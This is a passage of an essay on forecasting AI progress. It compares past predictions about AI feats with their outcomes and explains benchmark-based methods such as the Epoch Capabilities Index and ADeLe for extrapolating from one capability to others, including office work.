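In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) reports that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, expected ChatGPT to start doing things in the real world, such as filling out online forms and booking restaurants. He later said there was "no question" that OpenAI would manage it.

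In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the optimism to the success of programming agents. These could already carry out long sequences of steps, and it seemed natural that the skill would carry over to other work. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport concluded that none of this had happened by the end of the year, and that no other kind of work had an equivalent of the programming agents.

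This is the most relevant modern case, but Newport reconstructed the reasoning himself, and neither Altman nor Weil mentions programming in the remarks quoted. Programming is also closer to office work than an olympiad is, since programming and office work both involve long tasks and software tools. Still, DeepSeek later found that training on programming and web search did not improve the use of other tools, which suggests that the expected carry-over was weak.

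Altman also wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, and being a year or two early is a much smaller error than Simon's. By late 2026 the best model could complete most of the simulated workdays in one benchmark, though most models could complete very few.

Forecasters without products to sell did not overestimate AI's usefulness in the same way. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI and two other groups, analyses a survey of predictions for that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

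The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives one example of an overestimate and one of an underestimate. Survey respondents expected a benchmark score of 88 percent, and the actual score was 81. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be 18 billion dollars, and it reached about 20 billion. High revenue does not show that AI is useful at many kinds of work, because programming customers alone can bring in a lot of money. But if forecasters had generally expected AI to become useful at everything too soon, they would probably have overestimated its sales.

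### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Reasoning | Outcome | Argued from a feat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: machines will match the range of the human mind in "a visible future" | Programs can prove theorems and play checkers, and may solve problems as people do | Still far off in 2020 | Yes |
| Hofstadter, 1979: only a generally intelligent program will beat everyone at chess | Champion chess needs general intelligence | Deep Blue, a narrow program, beat the champion in 1997 | No; general ability had to come first |
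| Christiano, 2022: under 8% for IMO gold by 2025 | The hardest problems look very hard for machines | Gold standard in July 2025 | No |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022: at most one of seven milestones by 2026 | All seven would be easy if AGI were near | Both conceded in 2023 | No |
| Tournament, 2022: 2.3% and 8.6% for IMO gold | Varied, with general doubts about AI progress | Gold standard in July 2025 | No |
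| Altman, Weil and Benioff, 2025: agents will do much ordinary work | Success in programming, according to Newport | Little success outside programming that year | Partly |
| Survey on 2025 progress | Estimates for separate measures | About right on benchmarks, too low on revenue | No |

In the table, some forecasters judged a feat too distant and some expected breadth too soon after a feat happened, but no real person is clearly on record as making the first error and then the second. The forecaster in the invented timetable made both, as did the imaginary manager in Dreyfuss and Raux's model.

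The cases are also a poor sample, because people remember Simon and Hofstadter for being famous and wrong. A forecaster who quietly predicted in 1979 that a narrow program would win at chess is less likely to appear in a history of AI.

### Other explanations for the errors

Forecasters had little evidence to use for the olympiad. Christiano described the bet as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. Investment in theorem-proving had been low, so progress could speed up suddenly if a large company decided to work on it. It was natural to start from a low probability for a dramatic event that had to happen within four years. This explains the underestimates at least as well as assuming a general factor does.

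The tournament suggests that giving low probabilities usually works. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, which a theory about how people judge AI can't explain. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

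Slow deployment could make AI look narrower than it is. A company may need years to connect a capable system to its records, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. This explains part of the gap between what agents can do and how much they have changed ordinary work, but not all of it, because leading models also fell short when Epoch AI tested them directly on its own work.

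Missing senses and memory explain why a system that reasons well still can't wash dishes or remember a customer, but not why anyone expected it to. A forecaster may have overlooked the missing faculty because every human mathematician has hands and a memory, so this explanation is compatible with the forecaster having assumed a general factor.

The strongest alternative explanation for the 2025 forecasts is that the forecasters had incentives to exaggerate. Altman, Weil and Benioff all worked for companies that sell AI, and bold forecasts attract customers and investors. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on "most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, a period that has not yet ended. Newport reports in *Why isn't AI taking our jobs* that Altman has since said he was "delighted" to be wrong about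 a jobs apocalypse. But the tournament paid its participants for accuracy, so an incentive to exaggerate can't explain why they judged the medal so unlikely.

### The objection from later breadth

People who treated the 2025 medals as a sign of general progress can point out that, within about a year, leading models were much better at operating computers, reading images and carrying out long tasks such as OpenAI's research work. On this evidence, forecasters who expected broader abilities to follow the medals were more accurate than those who dismissed the medals as a mathematical curiosity.

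OpenAI's announcement gave a reason to expect this. According to the text reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, AI had moved through four mathematics benchmarks whose problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. A model that can reason for longer without errors may be better at long tasks in any subject. The methods were also meant to be general.

The best evidence on what followed comes from Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which checks ten forecasts from January 2026 against the state of AI on 13 August. For each of five kinds of task, the forecaster had picked an easier milestone, with about an 80 percent chance of falling by the end of the year, and a harder one, with about 20 percent. Two of the five make a useful comparison:

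| Chance given in January | Mathematics | Organising an event |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem: done | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests: unclear |
| 20% | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: "very clearly far from" done |

The forecaster had considered the two tasks in each row equally likely, but by August AI had done much better at mathematics. Planning weddings takes no rare human talent, and customers would pay for an AI that could do it, but the forecaster thought agents still lacked the reliability and judgment. It is less certain that the paper counts as a success, because several people doubted that an AI could explain its research well enough to write it up unaided.

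The other results support the objection. One model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours without special training for it. Progress was roughly on schedule in video and in logistics, the weakest category in this comparison. Overall, Planned Obsolescence estimates that AI reached the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than forecast. The forecaster notes that easily specified milestones tend to be easier for AI, so the list may make progress look broader than it was.

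The objection is therefore right about the direction of progress but less convincing about how much the medals revealed. Language models also became much broader in the year after AlphaProof's silver-standard result, although AlphaProof could only prove theorems. Developers were improving general models throughout, so broader abilities would probably have followed almost any AI result of 2024 or 2025. The 2025 medals are better evidence than AlphaProof's result because language models earned them, but even then the broader abilities did not arrive evenly or all at once.

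### How strong the asymmetry is

Since 2021, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI at mathematics, and they did so by a large margin in the bet, the tournament and the January 2026 forecasts. This tendency does not hold for every feat or period. Simon and Newell, for example, expected a computer to become chess champion thirty years too soon.

The evidence that people expect breadth too soon is weaker. Simon and Newell were decades too early, but the 2025 agent forecasts may have been early by only a year or two and came from people with a commercial interest. Survey respondents that year underestimated revenue, and the January 2026 forecaster was, if anything, too cautious overall. The evidence from recent years supports "mathematics came sooner than expected" much better than "everything else came later than expected".

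Only Hofstadter's expectations clearly came from assuming a general factor. The assumption probably influenced Barnett and Besiroglu's list, and also the hopes for agents if Newport is right about the reasoning behind them. The tournament's numbers count against the strict form of the assumption, and Christiano explicitly rejected it for olympiad problems. His announced update gives a direct measure of how closely he linked a feat to general ability. The link was modest, since a gold medal would double his odds of powerful AI by 2040 but still leave it less likely than not.

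## How to extrapolate from a feat

Christiano decided by intuition how far an olympiad medal should change his forecast. Researchers have since measured how well an AI model's results on some tasks predict its results on others, so a forecaster can now replace part of that intuition with data.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

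expected score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. A computer chooses all the values together to make the formula fit the known scores as closely as possible.

D therefore measures how hard a benchmark is for AI models. A benchmark that people find easy gets a high D if models do badly on it. This avoids the mistake of Dreyfuss and Raux's imaginary manager, who judged an AI by what people find hard.

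Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their scale puts GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 3, the formula gives:

- GPT-4o: S(3 × −0.23) = 33 percent
- GPT-5: S(3 × 0.65) = 88 percent

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variance. But Ho and colleagues had fitted it to those same scores, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

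A better test is whether capability predicts something outside the index. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models, kept the rest for checking, and found that capability accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62 percent, so combining scores usually gave better predictions than using one score.

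FrontierMath alone accounted for 97 percent of the variation in success at long tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems that success in mathematics predicts success at long tasks, because only about ten models had both measures and newer models tend to be better at both.

The index can also produce predictions that no one can check. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, used Anthropic's version of the index to predict a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's collection was 30 hours.

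Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its field, and a model with fewer than four benchmark results gets no score. A forecaster could therefore have inferred almost nothing about AlphaProof's place on the index from its olympiad result.

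Epoch AI also has separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with 160 overall. However, because Epoch AI scales every field to the same general level, the field indices would not show it if all models were far better at mathematics than at software by human standards.

### Predicting from one score

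Suppose a forecaster knows one score for a new model and wants to predict its score in a different field. Epoch AI's median rank correlation between benchmarks from different categories was 0.68. Treating this as an ordinary correlation, the forecaster can apply the same prediction rule as for human mathematicians. For a model 2 standard deviations above other models on the first benchmark:

- The expected score on the second is 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 standard deviations above average.
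- The scatter around that is √(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73.
- The 95 percent range is 1.36 ± 1.96 × 0.73, or about −0.1 to +2.8.

The model will probably be better than most other models on the second benchmark, but it could be slightly below average or the best of all.

These standard deviations measure differences between AI models, so the prediction doesn't show how the new model compares with people. Suppose, using invented figures, that models average 40 percent on an office benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that clerks average 80 percent. The new model's expected score is 53.6 percent, with a range of about 39 to 68. Even at the top of that range, a model that is excellent compared with other models scores well below the clerks' average.

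The correlation of 0.68 is also probably too high for comparing models released at the same time, because Epoch AI's data mix old and new models. If it were 0.5, the expected score would fall to +1.0 and the range would widen to −0.7 to +2.7.

Several scores predict a model's other results much better than one does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five well-chosen benchmarks predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five covered graduate-level science, very hard exam questions, competitive programming, general knowledge and abstract puzzles.

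Prediction also works for agents, whose tasks are closer to office work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) predicted missing scores on 54 measures from agentic benchmarks. The median error was 6.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, 46 percent lower than with a simple baseline. But all these methods need other models' scores on the target benchmark, and many jobs have no benchmark.

### Do benchmarks of paid work measure something separate?

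If benchmarks of paid work depended on the same ability as exam questions, a model's exam score would be a good guide to its rank at work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this on a leaderboard from July 2026. Four of the leaderboard's twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and software tools. The main analysis used 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve.

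The first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. Before the analysis, Zhu had fixed four hypotheses and a pass mark for each:

| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Supported |
| 2a. That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Supported |
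| 2b. Removing the effect of date shrinks it | A fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor after removing the effect of date | Only one factor found | Not supported |
| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A clear gain overall, and on most of the four benchmarks | A clear gain overall and on three of the four | Supported with linear methods only |

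The near miss on 2b means little either way, since the plausible range for the fall ran from −5 to 33 points.

The third and fourth results differ because they come from different kinds of test. The third comes from a structural test, which counts a second factor only if it is larger than random data would usually produce, a high standard with 96 configurations. The fourth comes from a predictive test, in which even a small improvement counts if it is consistent. A single index accounted for 77 percent of the variance in economic scores that Zhu had held back, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. So the scores had slightly more than one dimension, but the excess was too small for the structural test to detect.

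The extra dimensions improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks at least as much as for those measuring paid work. With decision trees as the prediction method instead, the single index did better than the three factors, although the trees predicted economic scores less accurately overall.

The 77 percent is the best evidence for the olympiad inference in this part of the literature, because a model's general score predicted its rank well on tasks that resemble work. But Zhu predicted each economic benchmark partly from the other three, so the test does not show how well academic scores alone would have done. Release date and model size alone accounted for 46 percent. Like the 0.68, these figures compare models only with one another.

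### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

ADeLe (AI evaluation with demand levels) predicts success on individual questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model rates each question on these scales, and people checked a sample of its ratings.

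A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its level on the second ability is 2 and the task demands 4, and its high level on the third ability does not make up for this.

A forecaster could use the scales to rate a job that has no benchmark. Checking invoices all day might rate low on quantitative reasoning but high on attention and on "volume", which reflects the amount of work. An olympiad problem would have a very different profile.

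Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each model, they trained a program to predict from a question's demand ratings whether the model would get it right. The table shows how well the program distinguished later successes from failures. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is for a language model they trained to make the same predictions from the question's text.

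| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Text of the question |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Predictions became less accurate as the questions became less familiar, especially for the strongest models. For GPT-4o, AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. One likely reason is that few questions were hard enough to show where o1 would fail.

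Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method has an accuracy of about 88 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. This "accuracy" seems to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share of correct predictions on new tasks.

The ADeLe Team argues that its scales are better than the Epoch index because a model's ability levels do not depend on which other models are in the sample. This is an advantage, since values on the index can shift when Epoch AI adds data. The team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that language models have jagged profiles but only one to three underlying abilities. That argument is weaker, because one factor can describe how models differ from each other even if each model is very uneven, as in the clock-reading example.

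The 2025 version of ADeLe covers only text, includes few tasks in which a model has to act and respond to what happens, and has no results for recent models. For now, it is more useful for listing what a job demands than for estimating exact probabilities.

### Six questions about a new feat

Where no measured prediction covers the job, a forecaster can still ask how the AI achieved the feat and what the job needs.

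1. *Did a general-purpose model do it, or a specialised system?* AlphaProof could not have answered an email, however hard the theorems it proved. OpenAI attributed its May 2026 disproof of a famous geometry conjecture to a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. A model like that can at least attempt office work.
2. *What did the developers train it to do?* Training on mathematics carries over weakly to distant skills. If the developers also trained the model on office tasks, that training is a better reason to expect office skill than the feat is.
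3. *Could a program or an expert check the answers?* Checking lets developers train a model on its own successes and pick one good attempt out of many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes a research loop in which people select verifiable problems, models search for ideas and proof software checks the answers. Progress will probably be slower on a job where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.
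4. *How much computation and human help did it take, and how many attempts failed?* When OpenAI tried the First Proof research problems in February 2026, its staff interacted with the models by hand during the process. For the ten results published that summer, according to OpenAI's announcement, people prepared the manuscripts together with the model. Help of this kind makes a feat weaker evidence about what the model can do alone. Failures matter because a mathematician can ignore the problems a model did not solve, but an employer needs nearly every invoice checked.
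5. *How near is the target task to the feat?* ADeLe's predictions were worse for new tasks than for familiar ones, and worse still for new benchmarks. Two tasks are near if they make similar demands on the model, even if people find one much harder than the other.
6. *Does the target need a faculty that the system lacks?* A system without hands cannot load a dishwasher, and one that keeps no record of past work cannot apply last month's correction. Any such gap overrides favourable answers to the other five questions.

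These questions come from the cases and experiments described so far. Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters who use them do better.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. A forecaster might want to use this to predict whether AI will soon solve many more open problems and whether it will soon check a company's invoices unaided.

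The model seems to work in a fairly general way. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, without an elaborate system built around each problem. But outsiders cannot try an unreleased model on other tasks, and its training is not public, so the first two questions have no firm answer. There was better evidence for the summer's ten results. eWeek reports that, according to the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, the public model Claude Fable reproduced roughly half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt. Those results, at least, did not all depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's model.

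The answers were unusually easy to check, and many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

The model needed little help, although people chose the problems. Results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average. Constantin mentions two exceptions to the standard procedure, one of them a paper that a person had edited for readability. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them. That rate is extraordinary for open problems, but it can't be used to calculate how often the model would process invoices correctly.

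For further open problems, nearly all the answers are favourable. The new task is almost the same as the old one, a computer can often check the result, and the model needs no new ability. A forecaster should expect many more solutions soon, especially to problems like those the model has already solved.

Processing invoices is much less similar to the manuscript work. A clerk has to read scanned pages, notice when a supplier has billed twice, follow the company's own rules and know when to ask someone. The model's performance on the manuscripts provides almost no evidence about whether it can do these things. It does suggest that the model is more capable in general than earlier ones. By the calculation with 0.68, this is a reason to expect it to do better at office work than most other models, but not to expect it to do the work as well as a clerk.

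Direct tests are more useful here than inferences from the proofs. An employer who wants to know whether a model can check invoices could give it a hundred old ones with known errors and count how many errors it finds. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the leading model for computer use and professional work as well as mathematics, which supports a forecast of broad improvement. But that description, too, only compares models with each other, and even a later version of Astra fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's test.

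### Forecasting a feat that has not happened

The same questions apply to an expected feat, but they concern the feat's demands instead of the job's. They are whether anyone can check attempts at it, whether practice problems are plentiful, whether a well-funded developer is working on it, and whether it needs a faculty that current systems lack. Models' performance on ordinary tasks matters only where the feat needs the same abilities.

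An unrelated weakness should change a forecast very little. Suppose a forecaster gives a mathematical feat a 50 percent chance of happening within two years, then learns that current models misread clocks. Suppose also that such a weakness is 90 percent likely if the feat will happen within two years and 95 percent likely if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the feat falls to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49 percent.

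Next, the forecaster learns that a large company has begun training a model on problems of this kind, with automatic checking. If such training is 60 percent likely when the feat is near and 20 percent likely when it is not, the probability that the feat is near rises from 49 percent to about 74 percent.

Even an AI's weakness at the feat itself can be a poor guide to when it will succeed, if developers can train for the feat. Writing about the 2025 olympiad, Scientific American said AI systems had failed "spectacularly" at this sort of problem until that year.

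Some ordinary weaknesses are relevant. A model that loses track of a long list of instructions may also lose track of a long proof, so Litt had good reason to consider planning and consistency when judging how far off research mathematics was. A model that does worse than its contemporaries on most benchmarks is also less likely to be the first to achieve a feat, since scores on different benchmarks correlate across models. When every current model has the same weakness, as with clocks in 2025, the weakness is no reason to favour one model over another, and little reason to think the feat is far away.
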